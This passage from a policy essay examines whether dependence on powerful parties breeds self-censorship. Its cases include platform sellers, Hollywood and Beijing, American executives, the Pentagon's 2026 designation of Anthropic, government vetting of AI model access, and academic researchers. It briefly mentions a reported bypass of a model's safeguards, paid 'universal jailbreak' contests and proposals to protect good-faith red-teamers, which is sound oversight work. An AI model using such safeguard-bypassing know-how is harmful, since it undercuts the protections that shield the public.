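For firms, some of the best evidence of private disagreement comes from a US investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. *Big Tech and US Competition Policy* (2020) records that the House antitrust subcommittee held seven hearings, obtained nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people. The House Judiciary Committee's *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* (2020) describes widespread fear among businesses that depended on the platforms. Many were uneasy that their livelihood rested on what they saw as "unaccountable and arbitrary power", which is almost word for word the republican complaint.

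The report found that many sellers lived in fear of Amazon because it could suspend them or remove their products. A lawyer for app developers told staff that his clients would not speak out because they feared retaliation by Apple and suspected that someone was monitoring their private communications. The platforms had used their powers to suspend accounts and reject apps, usually citing a breach of their rules, but they did not need to demand silence. The businesses kept quiet in public and told investigators what they thought in confidence, which makes this one of the clearer examples of anticipatory deference.

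We can't tell from this evidence how common the fear was, because staff working for the Democratic majority sought complaints, satisfied sellers had little reason to come forward, and some critics stood to gain if Congress weakened the platforms.

### Hollywood and Beijing

Chinese officials decide which foreign films reach a market of 1.4 billion people. PEN America's *Made in Hollywood, Censored by Beijing* (2020) found that screenwriters, producers and directors were changing scripts and deleting scenes to avoid offending the officials. PEN America, which campaigns for writers' freedom of expression, feared that this self-censorship would come to seem normal.

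In 1997 Disney released *Kundun*, a film about the Dalai Lama, and China punished the studio by blocking its films for a time. Disney's chief executive later apologised to the Chinese premier. Emails that hackers stole from Sony in 2014 show how cautious a studio can be once it has learned from such punishments. In the film *Pixels*, aliens were supposed to blow a hole in the Great Wall. No censor had asked Sony to cut the scene, and its representative in China thought it might not cause trouble, but advised dropping it because it would not help the film's release there.

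This might be ordinary commerce. A studio that removes the Great Wall scene to sell tickets in Shanghai resembles one that dubs a comedy into Mandarin. Films never intended for China are a better test. If a studio drops such a film because officials might retaliate against its other films or its theme park, it is avoiding a penalty rather than seeking Chinese ticket sales for that film. PEN America's cases include both motives, often in the same company.

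In *PEN America imposes double standards of free expression in Hollywood*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Zhang (2020) replied that PEN America's report was itself an attempt to tell Hollywood what to do, in the service of American political goals. Studios also face pressure from Washington, but that doesn't show that they were unafraid of Beijing.

### American executives and the White House

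In September 2025, months after Donald Trump returned to office, the Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld held a private meeting of chief executives in the United States. Most said that Trump's policies had harmed their businesses, and 76 per cent said that his health secretary was endangering public health. Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025) noted that few would say such things publicly. Sonnenfeld said they feared being marginalised. In Fortune (2026), Bill George, a former head of the medical company Medtronic, said the many chief executives he knew were very afraid of retribution.

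Some companies also tried to please the president by giving money for his inauguration and his new White House ballroom. Quartz described a loyalty score that the White House reportedly kept for large companies and could consult when one asked for a tariff exemption or approval of a merger. Under such a system even a sincere compliment would help a company, so compliments would reveal little about what executives believed. Not every friendly executive was afraid. The Week's *Leadership*, a round-up of press comment, suggests that technology chiefs had found that being friendly to Trump benefited them, since he supported their plans for AI.

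The comparison with Trump's first term is useful because the president was the same man and the office had much the same legal powers. Executives broke with him openly in 2017 over his response to a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville. Carmel, a management scholar, studied about 200 leading chief executives in 2018 and found that even then most stayed publicly neutral, often for fear of retaliation. But in January 2026 the head of the US Chamber of Commerce urged executives to be "fearless" without mentioning Trump by name.

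Trump's use of power had changed most. OPB's *Trump is tightening the screws on corporate America* (2025) reported that in his second term he imposed sweeping tariffs, had the government take stakes in technology companies and won concessions from law firms, universities and media companies. Silence grew as punishment became more likely, which supports Carter and the other defenders of negative liberty more than it supports republicans, who would expect a good deal of deference to the office regardless of who held it or how he behaved.

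### How the cases compare

| Case | Earlier punishment | Demand | Different private view | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish press and politicians | Yes | Sometimes | Often | Anticipatory deference mixed with careerism |
| Norway after 2010 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Giving in to pressure, then a bargain |
| UN votes and American aid | Varies | Often | Unknown | Mostly bargaining |
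| Sellers and app developers | Yes | None for silence | Yes | Anticipatory deference |
| Hollywood studios | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Anticipatory deference mixed with commerce |
| American executives | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Anticipatory deference mixed with ingratiation |

Each of these powers had punished someone, so none of the cases proves that unused power is enough to produce deference. They do support the weaker claim that a few punishments can produce deference for years, among people who were never punished and on matters the powerful party never raised. That should still worry anyone designing a gatekeeper. Moscow brought down one Finnish cabinet in 1958, and two decades later Finnish politicians were still guessing whom it would accept.

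These cases are also famous because somebody deferred. Historians seldom write about a small state that ignored a large neighbour without incident, or a seller that criticised Amazon and kept its account. Any estimate of how often dependence leads to deference would have to include such cases.

### What made defiance possible

Some dependents did resist. Norway's oil and gas made it less vulnerable to Chinese trade pressure, as PRI (2012) pointed out. Its inability to comply also protected it. Ministers did not control the Nobel Committee, so they could not guarantee its conduct as China demanded, and China eventually settled for something else.

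Finland's armed forces had fought the Soviet Union, and one commander, Lauri Sutela, sometimes kept information from the president in case he gave way. *Helsingin Sanomat*, the country's largest newspaper, criticised Moscow through the 1950s under an owner with his own fortune and close American friends. In 1981 *Pravda* openly backed Ahti Karjalainen as the Centre Party's presidential candidate, but the party chose his rival. Time's *Pressures and profits of a special relationship with the Soviets* called *Pravda*'s nudging "graceless".

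Firms that resisted usually had something the powerful party couldn't take away. Quentin Tarantino, whose contract let him decide the final version of his films, refused to recut *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood* for China in 2019. The speaker maker Sonos sued Google over patents in January 2020 and testified to the House subcommittee. Its executives told *The New York Times* that Amazon had also copied its technology, but that they couldn't risk suing both companies at once.

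In 2025 Trump issued orders against several law firms whose work or staff he disliked. Four sued, and federal judges ruled for all of them. Others made deals with the White House, though they could have gone to the same courts. A judge could strike down an order but couldn't bring back clients who had left because they wanted a firm on good terms with the government. In the earlier calculation, the courts reduced a firm's chance of being punished by an order but not its chance of losing clients.

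Acting together can protect people where courts don't, and some of the executives' critics have urged them to do so. Suppose a government can punish only five large companies at a time without damaging the economy. If five speak out, each is sure to be punished, but if 100 do, each faces a 5 per cent risk. But nobody wants to be among the first five. Acting together would also give much less protection against a power that could easily punish all 100, for instance by cancelling a licence that each of them needed.

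## AI firms and governments under American control of model access, 2025–2026

In 2026 the American government began deciding who could use some of the most advanced AI models, although Congress had passed no law to license them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without such a law officials have to improvise with export controls and with powers meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of government systems. They used both against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

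These measures were interference, so Anthropic's treatment is weak evidence of what dependence does by itself. The behaviour of rivals, contractors and customers that the government had left alone is better evidence. But they had all watched the government punish somebody else, so their behaviour can't show whether dependence would have the same effects without any interference.

### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

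The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits were only contractual. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. In July 2025, with both limits in place, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

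In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and believed that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security.

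Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated matters.

If the Pentagon had only bought its AI elsewhere, it would arguably have been withdrawing an offer, which Pettit does not count as interference. Driving away Anthropic's private customers, however, was a penalty. The company told the court that it might lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement.

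### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures in March and ruled in August that most of them were unlawful. The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the other law in September, by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the second ruling and how the two laws differ.

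| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | Anthropic had criticised it in public | Anthropic had refused a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

Lin concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". The Pentagon wrote its four-page justification after the public announcements, and argued in it that the company had become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official who wrote the justification emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin thought this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

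The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation. The lesson for other companies depends on which judges are right about the Pentagon's motive. Lin's view implies that they should avoid criticising the government, while the D.C. Circuit's implies that they can say what they like but should accept the government's terms. The second lesson would leave debate freer and safeguards weaker.

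According to National Law Review, the Washington ruling gives the government power so wide that it could treat a software supplier as a risk because the supplier can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked could receive the same label, even if the restriction was lawful and made in good faith.

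On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

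### The government's security case

The government's defence partly resembles the republican complaint, but with the American military as the dependent party. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, also argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people.

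According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Pettit says much the same about kind masters. A republican who rejects the AI gatekeeper's good character as a safeguard therefore can't ask the Pentagon to rely on Anthropic's good character.

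In April, when the United States was fighting Iran, the court had also refused to pause the designation while the case went on. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

This case for the Pentagon's independence is reasonable, but it is a much better argument for changing suppliers than for punishing one. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI company it liked, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another. The danger was also smaller than officials first claimed. Anthropic couldn't alter an installed model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivery. That risk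 could justify keeping Claude out of military systems, but not Hegseth's original ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower and covers only work for the department.

### The June order and the approvals that followed

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026). Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations that defend important systems because the model was very good at finding exploitable software flaws. Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for the general public.

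The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, a reprint of Kevin Frazier's article for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the flaw as narrow. It also cites a security executive who thought the information Fable had given out was more useful to defenders than to attackers. Frazier objected that a few officials had acted in private on unpublished evidence.

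Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, including American customers it was still allowed to serve, because it wanted to be certain of complying with such a broad order. Even a company that was suing the government left a wide margin for error when it faced a vague rule and a heavy penalty, as Schauer's theory of chilling effects would predict. The department dropped the restrictions less than three weeks later.

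OpenAI then planned to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first, with the government "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in *The Guardian* cited by SAN (2026), an American news site. Two White House offices had asked for this arrangement. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had personally pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to get other agencies' agreement before even a limited release. Altman accepted the arrangement but told his staff he did not want to work this way in the long term.

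In July the same kind of control seemed to extend to both companies' cybersecurity programmes. Constantin, citing two anonymous sources who had spoken to CNBC, reported that the government now had to approve participating organisations. The White House said participation was "voluntary".

Both accounts could be true. No law required OpenAI to submit its customer list, so its participation was legally voluntary. But it had just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models. If Altman could have refused without consequences, the government was only making a request, but if he had good reason to expect an order like Anthropic's, the request carried a threat and was therefore interference, however polite.

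### How other companies behaved

Altman's decision comes closer to giving in to pressure than to anticipatory deference, judged by the three questions that identify such deference. Officials had punished a rival and told him what they wanted, which he privately disliked. The episode shows how much officials can achieve by punishing one company, but not that Altman would have offered the government a veto if nobody had asked.

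OpenAI's deal to supply the Pentagon is harder to interpret. OpenAI agreed to it on the same day that Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. The simplest explanation is commercial, since a rival had just lost a large customer. Homeland Security News Wire's *From Oversight to Coercion* notes that a single Pentagon AI contract can be worth billions of dollars and lead to other government work. If so, OpenAI would have wanted the contract even if it had nothing to fear.

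It is also unclear how much OpenAI conceded. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that OpenAI's deal included the kind of limits that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since he led the company that had lost the contract. If thezvi is right, OpenAI got terms like those Anthropic had sought by negotiating less publicly, which might suggest that the Pentagon minded the criticism more than the limits.

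More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic after the February announcements and, according to Lin's order, expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. One partner stopped using Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, though it may simply have been obeying Trump's order, which covered every federal agency. Defence contractors also began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to stop.

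Contractors had reason to be cautious even where the law allowed them to keep using Claude. Hegseth's announcement was much broader than the formal designation, which excluded Anthropic only from certain military systems. After the September ruling, National Law Review advised that the ban covered products used "as part of the performance" of a federal contract, but could not say whether that included an accounting tool or firm-wide software. It expected that some contractors might remove all Anthropic products to be safe. If they do, the government will have influenced purchases it never mentioned. However, these firms would be giving up a product, and most have no disagreement with the Pentagon to hide.

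Companies objected more safely through their trade associations, which can criticize the government without exposing any one member to retaliation. Four associations, whose members include many government contractors, argued in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the government broke its own procedures and probably violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Associations file such briefs routinely, though, and the members also had commercial reasons to object, since many build Claude into what they sell to the government.

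The associations warned that technology firms would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. If so, the government's power would lead some firms to look for other customers, and the firms most willing to accept its terms would stay. A later survey of government suppliers might then find widespread agreement with the Pentagon because it would miss the firms that had left, much as a survey of tenured professors can miss those who never got tenure.

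In October, seventeen former national security officials predicted instead that AI companies would stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Former officials can speak more freely than government suppliers. Several of the best-known signatories had also served Democratic presidents, so politics may explain some of their frankness. Their prediction is plausible, but it is not evidence that any developer has yet dropped a safeguard out of fear. AI company employees also warned of a chill on professional debate.

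Some people in the industry withheld sympathy because they disagreed with Anthropic. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the June order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. LeCun has long dismissed such warnings, so his remark need not have been an attempt to please the White House. Others defended Anthropic despite disagreeing with it. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) quotes two policy analysts who objected to the government's intervention and said that people should object even if they rejected Anthropic's ideas about regulation.

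### What defiance cost Anthropic

Anthropic is the best counterexample to the idea that dependents always defer. It refused a demand from its government, criticised officials by name and sued them within two weeks, and its business seems to have emerged from the dispute healthy. Prospect reports that the company took market share from OpenAI in 2026 and suggests that its defiance probably won it some customers. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation had done much damage, since reports valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion. We can't tell how much of this success came from defiance, because many customers may simply have liked its coding tools, and Lin's injunction limited the damage from March onwards.

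Like Norway and Sonos, Anthropic had something to fall back on. Most of its customers were private businesses, it could go to court, and the Pentagon wanted its models even while calling the company a danger. A start-up that sold only to the military would have been much weaker. Anthropic would also have been weaker under a global AI gatekeeper, which could have stopped it from training models for anyone.

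Anthropic also tried to stay on good terms with the government. In April, a month after suing it, the company briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it externally. It also spent substantial resources on securing critical software, at no charge to national security customers. This could be ingratiation, but Anthropic had always said it wanted to help defend the country, and the government was a valuable customer, so the same offer would have made sense even if the company had not been afraid.

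*From Oversight to Coercion* reports that Anthropic also quietly removed binding principles from its safety policy during its dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon was asking for something else, the right to use Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the change looks more like a response to competition from other AI developers.

### Allies look for alternatives

The June order also cut off access for foreign governments, which had done nothing to provoke it. Just Security's article points out the irony that the Pentagon had insisted no supplier should be able to cut it off from AI it needed, and then Washington made Anthropic cut off America's allies in the same way.

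Britain regained its access for safety testing and also went ahead with its sovereign AI programme. The two policies are compatible, because a country may need the best available models now and a substitute would take years to build.

According to Prospect, the June order strengthened the case of advisers who were already urging governments, including those of Ireland and Israel, to develop their own AI. Prospect names Canada and France among the countries building national systems. Three American companies control 85 per cent of Canada's cloud computing, the rented servers on which much of its software runs, so a Canadian model might still depend on American suppliers. Prospect expects many countries to start with Chinese models that anyone can download and run. Neither the United States nor China could switch these off remotely, but a country that wanted newer versions would depend on Chinese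 developers to release them.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests that a temporary loss of access would not by itself justify the expense of a national model. Suppose a state gets benefits worth 100 a year from an American model. It could keep a national model in reserve at a cost of 20 a year, which would provide benefits worth 60 a year if the American one became unavailable. A three-week interruption is about 6 per cent of a year, so the reserve model would save

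0.06 × 60 = 3.6

That is much less than 20. On these figures, the reserve would break even only if the state expected to be without the American model at least a third of the time. A government that builds one anyway may fear a much longer interruption or hope to create jobs. It may also want to speak more freely to Washington, since with the reserve it would lose 40 instead of 100 in a full year without access. A republican would approve of this last reason because the state, though still dependent on the United States, would have less to lose by disagreeing.

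Allied governments have therefore shown more visible signs of seeking alternatives than of deferring. This may be partly because the search is easier to see, since governments announce new AI programmes but have no reason to announce that a minister left a criticism out of a speech. Historians learned what Finnish leaders really thought from diaries, and no diaries from this year have been published yet.

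### Limits on the power to punish AI companies

In October, Cato Institute analyst Londoño (2026) argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that policymakers had moved quickly to limit what AI companies can do but had set few clear limits on the government's power to sanction them. He concluded that this endangers constitutionally protected speech, and that limits on the government are as urgent as limits on the companies.

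His argument supports part of the republican causal claim, since it treats the existence of a poorly limited power as a threat to speech. But it also fits Schauer's theory that people keep quiet when they can't tell which acts will bring a penalty. Clearer rules would satisfy Schauer, but a republican would also require that somebody could enforce them against the president. Cato isn't neutral either, since it joined a brief on Anthropic's side and generally favours less regulation.

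AI can be regulated while the government's power over AI companies is limited. In July, Londoño (2026) suggested in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the government's informal methods might be worse than an "FDA for AI", a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A drug company at least knows which agency will decide and which law applies. An AI regulator of that kind could refuse more models than the White House has and still leave companies less exposed to officials' displeasure.

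Two changes in the autumn did little to limit the government's discretion. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but is not enforceable in court. In October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". This office may make the government's decisions more consistent, but the accord left intact the export and procurement powers that officials had used against Anthropic. Anthropic's signature is weak evidence of deference, because the company had long supported AI regulation and, two weeks after signing, asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case.

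Congress could set firmer limits, and members of the newly elected Congress want to regulate AI. But Londoño (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who says he prefers light regulation. A light law might leave AI companies mostly alone while requiring officials to give reasons and hear appeals before cutting off a model. However, the president would have to accept limits on powers that his administration has been using.

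### When the gatekeeper is an AI company

AI companies hold a similar power over businesses that build products on their models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it had sold to Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. In August 2026 OpenAI gave Cursor, another maker of programming tools, 76 days' notice that it intended to end access to its models on 12 November. It did so because SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models, had bought Cursor.

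Both suppliers wanted to avoid helping a competitor, as most businesses would, and neither was punishing criticism. But a start-up that relies on one supplier's models now has a reason to consider that supplier's interests before accepting a buyer. If it turns down an offer for this reason, the supplier has influenced the sale without acting, and perhaps without knowing. Windsurf and Cursor could turn to other suppliers, which limited how far either had to defer.

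Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, applies the same concern to the Pentagon dispute. He argues that a private company's contract had become one of the most important limits on how the American government used AI, although the company can change its terms and citizens cannot vote it out. He would put such limits into law. A statute against mass surveillance with AI would have bound the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and Anthropic would not have had to risk its business to defend the rule.

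## AI researchers who work by permission

Real AI researchers depend on several parties, while the researcher in the example needs only one licence from one gatekeeper. Someone who wants to test a company's best model usually needs an account that the company can close. A proper test requires trying to break the model's safeguards, which the terms of service may forbid. Only the company has the records of how people use the model. Few universities own enough computing power for large experiments, so researchers rent it or ask a company or government for time on its machines. Many also need grants, and foreigners need visas. Those who work inside an AI company rely on it for their pay, models and computers.

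Scholars in other fields have depended on funders and foreign governments for much longer, and several surveys record how they behaved.

### Health researchers on a list

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to withdraw five grants made by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected his proposal by two votes. In October a congressional staffer mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended all of them and withdrew no money.

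In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner surveyed the 162 researchers named in the affair, of whom 82 replied, and interviewed 30. Of those who replied, 51 per cent had since removed words such as "gay" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their grant applications. About 14 people (17 per cent) had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and a further 7 per cent had reframed their studies to make them less sensitive. Four people had changed jobs because of the controversy, including one who moved abroad and one who gave up academic research.

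Most respondents thought the affair had chilled research, but only about a third thought it had hurt their own chances of a grant. Kempner explains that respondents expected to keep their funding *because* they were censoring themselves. Asking dependents only whether they feel secure would therefore miss much of their deference.

The NIH's own project officers, who seem to have meant well, often advised applicants to remove the risky words. Many researchers considered the changes cosmetic. One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". But the new wording made it harder to find out what the NIH was paying for, and Kempner could not use keywords to check whether funding for research on sex had fallen. If an AI gatekeeper's staff gave the same advice, the gatekeeper could lose track of which of its safety tests people were examining.

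This is better evidence for the causal claim than most of the cases about states and firms, because nobody lost a grant. It still isn't a pure test, because Pettit counts a credible threat as interference, and the researchers had reason to take this threat seriously after Toomey came within two votes of succeeding.

Kempner also warns that she cannot prove the controversy caused the changes, because she had no comparison group and people were recalling decisions from the previous two or three years. Three researchers refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena their answers, while eight were eager to talk, so the sample could be biased in either direction. About a tenth of respondents felt proud to be on the list, and some became more determined to finish their work, though even they censored themselves in some ways.

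### Scholars who need access to China

Greitens and Truex (2019), in *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, studied people who depend on a foreign government for visas, archives and interviews. In 2018 they emailed 1,967 social scientists and historians based outside mainland China and received 562 complete replies.

| What scholars reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Believed that China had banned them | 2.1% |
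| Had trouble getting a visa | 5.1% |
| Were "invited to tea", meaning that officials questioned them | about 9% |
| Abandoned a project because it was too sensitive | 15.5% |
| Moved a project towards something less sensitive | 23.7% |
| Described a project differently while in China | 48.9% |

About 87 scholars had abandoned a project and 12 thought they were banned, a ratio of roughly seven to one. This ratio overstates how much more common fear was than punishment, because the question about bans covered only the past ten years, while the one about abandoned projects covered whole careers. Lesser obstacles were also common. Of those who used archives, 26 per cent had been refused at least once.

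Some of this caution protected other people. A foreign professor may lose a visa, but the Chinese colleague who arranged her interviews could face much worse. Many respondents regarded silence for a colleague's sake as an ethical duty and objected to calling it self-censorship. Such silence is still an effect of the government's power, but calling it servile would be unfair.

Vague limits seem to have caused much of the self-censorship. One respondent said of the boundary that "you only know when you have crossed it". Two thirds of respondents considered their research sensitive, though about the same share had never been told so or given any other direct sign of it by the government. Officials were more likely to warn a scholar's Chinese colleague than the scholar.

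Greitens and Truex suggest that a short visa delay may restrain people more than a long ban, because a banned scholar has no access left to lose. If so, a state that the gatekeeper had permanently refused could speak freely, while the middle-sized state's two-year permit is well suited to producing deference, even if nobody designed it to do so.

The survey gives republicans less support on how China compares with other pressures. Although 70 per cent agreed that self-censorship was a problem in their field, only 20 per cent rated political pressure from China as very important to their own research and publications, compared with 41 per cent for tenure and promotion and 35 per cent for funding. Scholars may notice fear more readily in their colleagues than in themselves, but a tenure committee at home may also have more influence over a paper than a ministry in China.

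The numbers are now old. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to China has shrunk markedly since they were collected. It also cites evidence that scholars inside the country censor themselves in response to party oversight, cautious publishers and signals from their peers.

### American scientists after the cancellations of 2025

In 2025 American researchers saw punishment on a scale that Kempner's respondents had only feared. The NIH and the National Science Foundation cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants that year, according to Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*.

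SciOPS, a survey panel run from Arizona State University, questioned 280 scientists at 131 universities. Two of its researchers report in The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* that more than a third had abandoned plans to study at least one topic because they feared for their work or careers, and that 43 per cent had told students or collaborators to be careful what they said in public. SciOPS also reports that 55 per cent had edited keywords in their proposals.

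That last figure is close to Kempner's 51 per cent, although no one in her study had lost any money. The share who gave up a topic was about twice as high as in hers. Perhaps people take small precautions as soon as they sense a threat and give up whole projects only when they see it carried out. The samples differ too much to be sure, because everyone Kempner surveyed had been a named target, while SciOPS drew its scientists at random from several fields.

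Ithaka S+R asked a much larger group about state laws. By late 2025, 21 states had passed laws restricting teaching on "divisive concepts" such as critical race theory, and 29 per cent of respondents in those states said they had avoided certain *research* topics because of state law or policy. If the laws mainly concern the classroom, this is a chilling effect in Schauer's sense, because people are avoiding work that the law still permits. But only about 3 per cent of the people Ithaka S+R contacted replied, and those who were angry or worried had the most reason to reply.

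Visas are another source of fear, and American AI laboratories employ many foreigners. In April 2025 the research group Bright Line Watch polled 760 political scientists. Times Higher Education reports that more than half were avoiding public communication such as social media, and that 78 per cent of those who were not American citizens were avoiding social media. Many of the non-citizens were worried about their immigration status, whereas a citizen who loses a grant can at least stay in the country and apply for another.

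Rebekah Tromble, a social scientist at George Washington University, launched a programme in February 2025 to advise researchers who faced harassment. She told Science, in *Trump’s ‘fear factor’* (2025), that she announced it quietly because the programme might have lost its funding if it attracted attention.

### Testing a model that its maker can withdraw

To find out whether an AI model will help someone build a weapon, an outside tester has to ask it to, and to the company she looks just like a person who wants the weapon. Health researchers don't have this problem. AI companies ban requests like hers for good reason, but the ban also covers people looking for flaws on the public's behalf.

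In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that prominent AI companies' terms of service, and the way the companies enforced them, discouraged honest safety testing. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They asked the major developers to promise a *legal* safe harbour, which would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits, and a *technical* one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. A researcher needs both, because a promise not to sue would not keep her experiments running if an automatic filter closed her account.

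Companies have since paid some outsiders to attack their models. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many dangerous subjects, and invited selected testers to try. In 2025 OpenAI ran a similar contest on biological risks that required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes find flaws, and it is often sensible to keep a working attack secret. But the company chooses the subject and the testers, and may decide what they can publish. Longpre and colleagues wanted protection for people no company had invited.

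A voluntary safe harbour would make reprisals less likely, which is all a defender of negative liberty could ask for. A republican would also ask whether the company could withdraw the promise after a tester embarrassed it, because the tester would then still be working by permission, though on better terms.

### Meta's outside researchers

Access can shape research even when the company granting it keeps every promise. Around the 2020 American election, Facebook's parent company, Meta, let academics run experiments on what its users saw. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says that the company did not pay the academics and that they had full independence. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, observed the whole project as an outsider.

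Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model. He called it "independence by permission", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. According to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*, the academics had the final say over their conclusions, but Meta held all the data and gave them only certain kinds.

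Meta's staff also influenced the order of the work. They expected the experiments that changed users' feeds to find no large effects, and Wagner says they pushed to finish those papers first. In remarks collected in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he told a reporter that one could read this as an attempt to weaken the case for regulation by making the first headlines reassuring. Another possible explanation is that researchers often finish the simplest studies first. The early papers did report that the changes had not reduced polarisation.

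A calculation with invented numbers shows how a host could mislead the public without altering a single result. Suppose there are 20 questions that outsiders could study with a company's data, and honest research would reveal a serious problem in 5 of them. The company supplies data for only 10, and its staff guess well enough to leave out 4 of the troublesome ones. The published record then shows

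1 ÷ 10 = 10% of studies finding a problem
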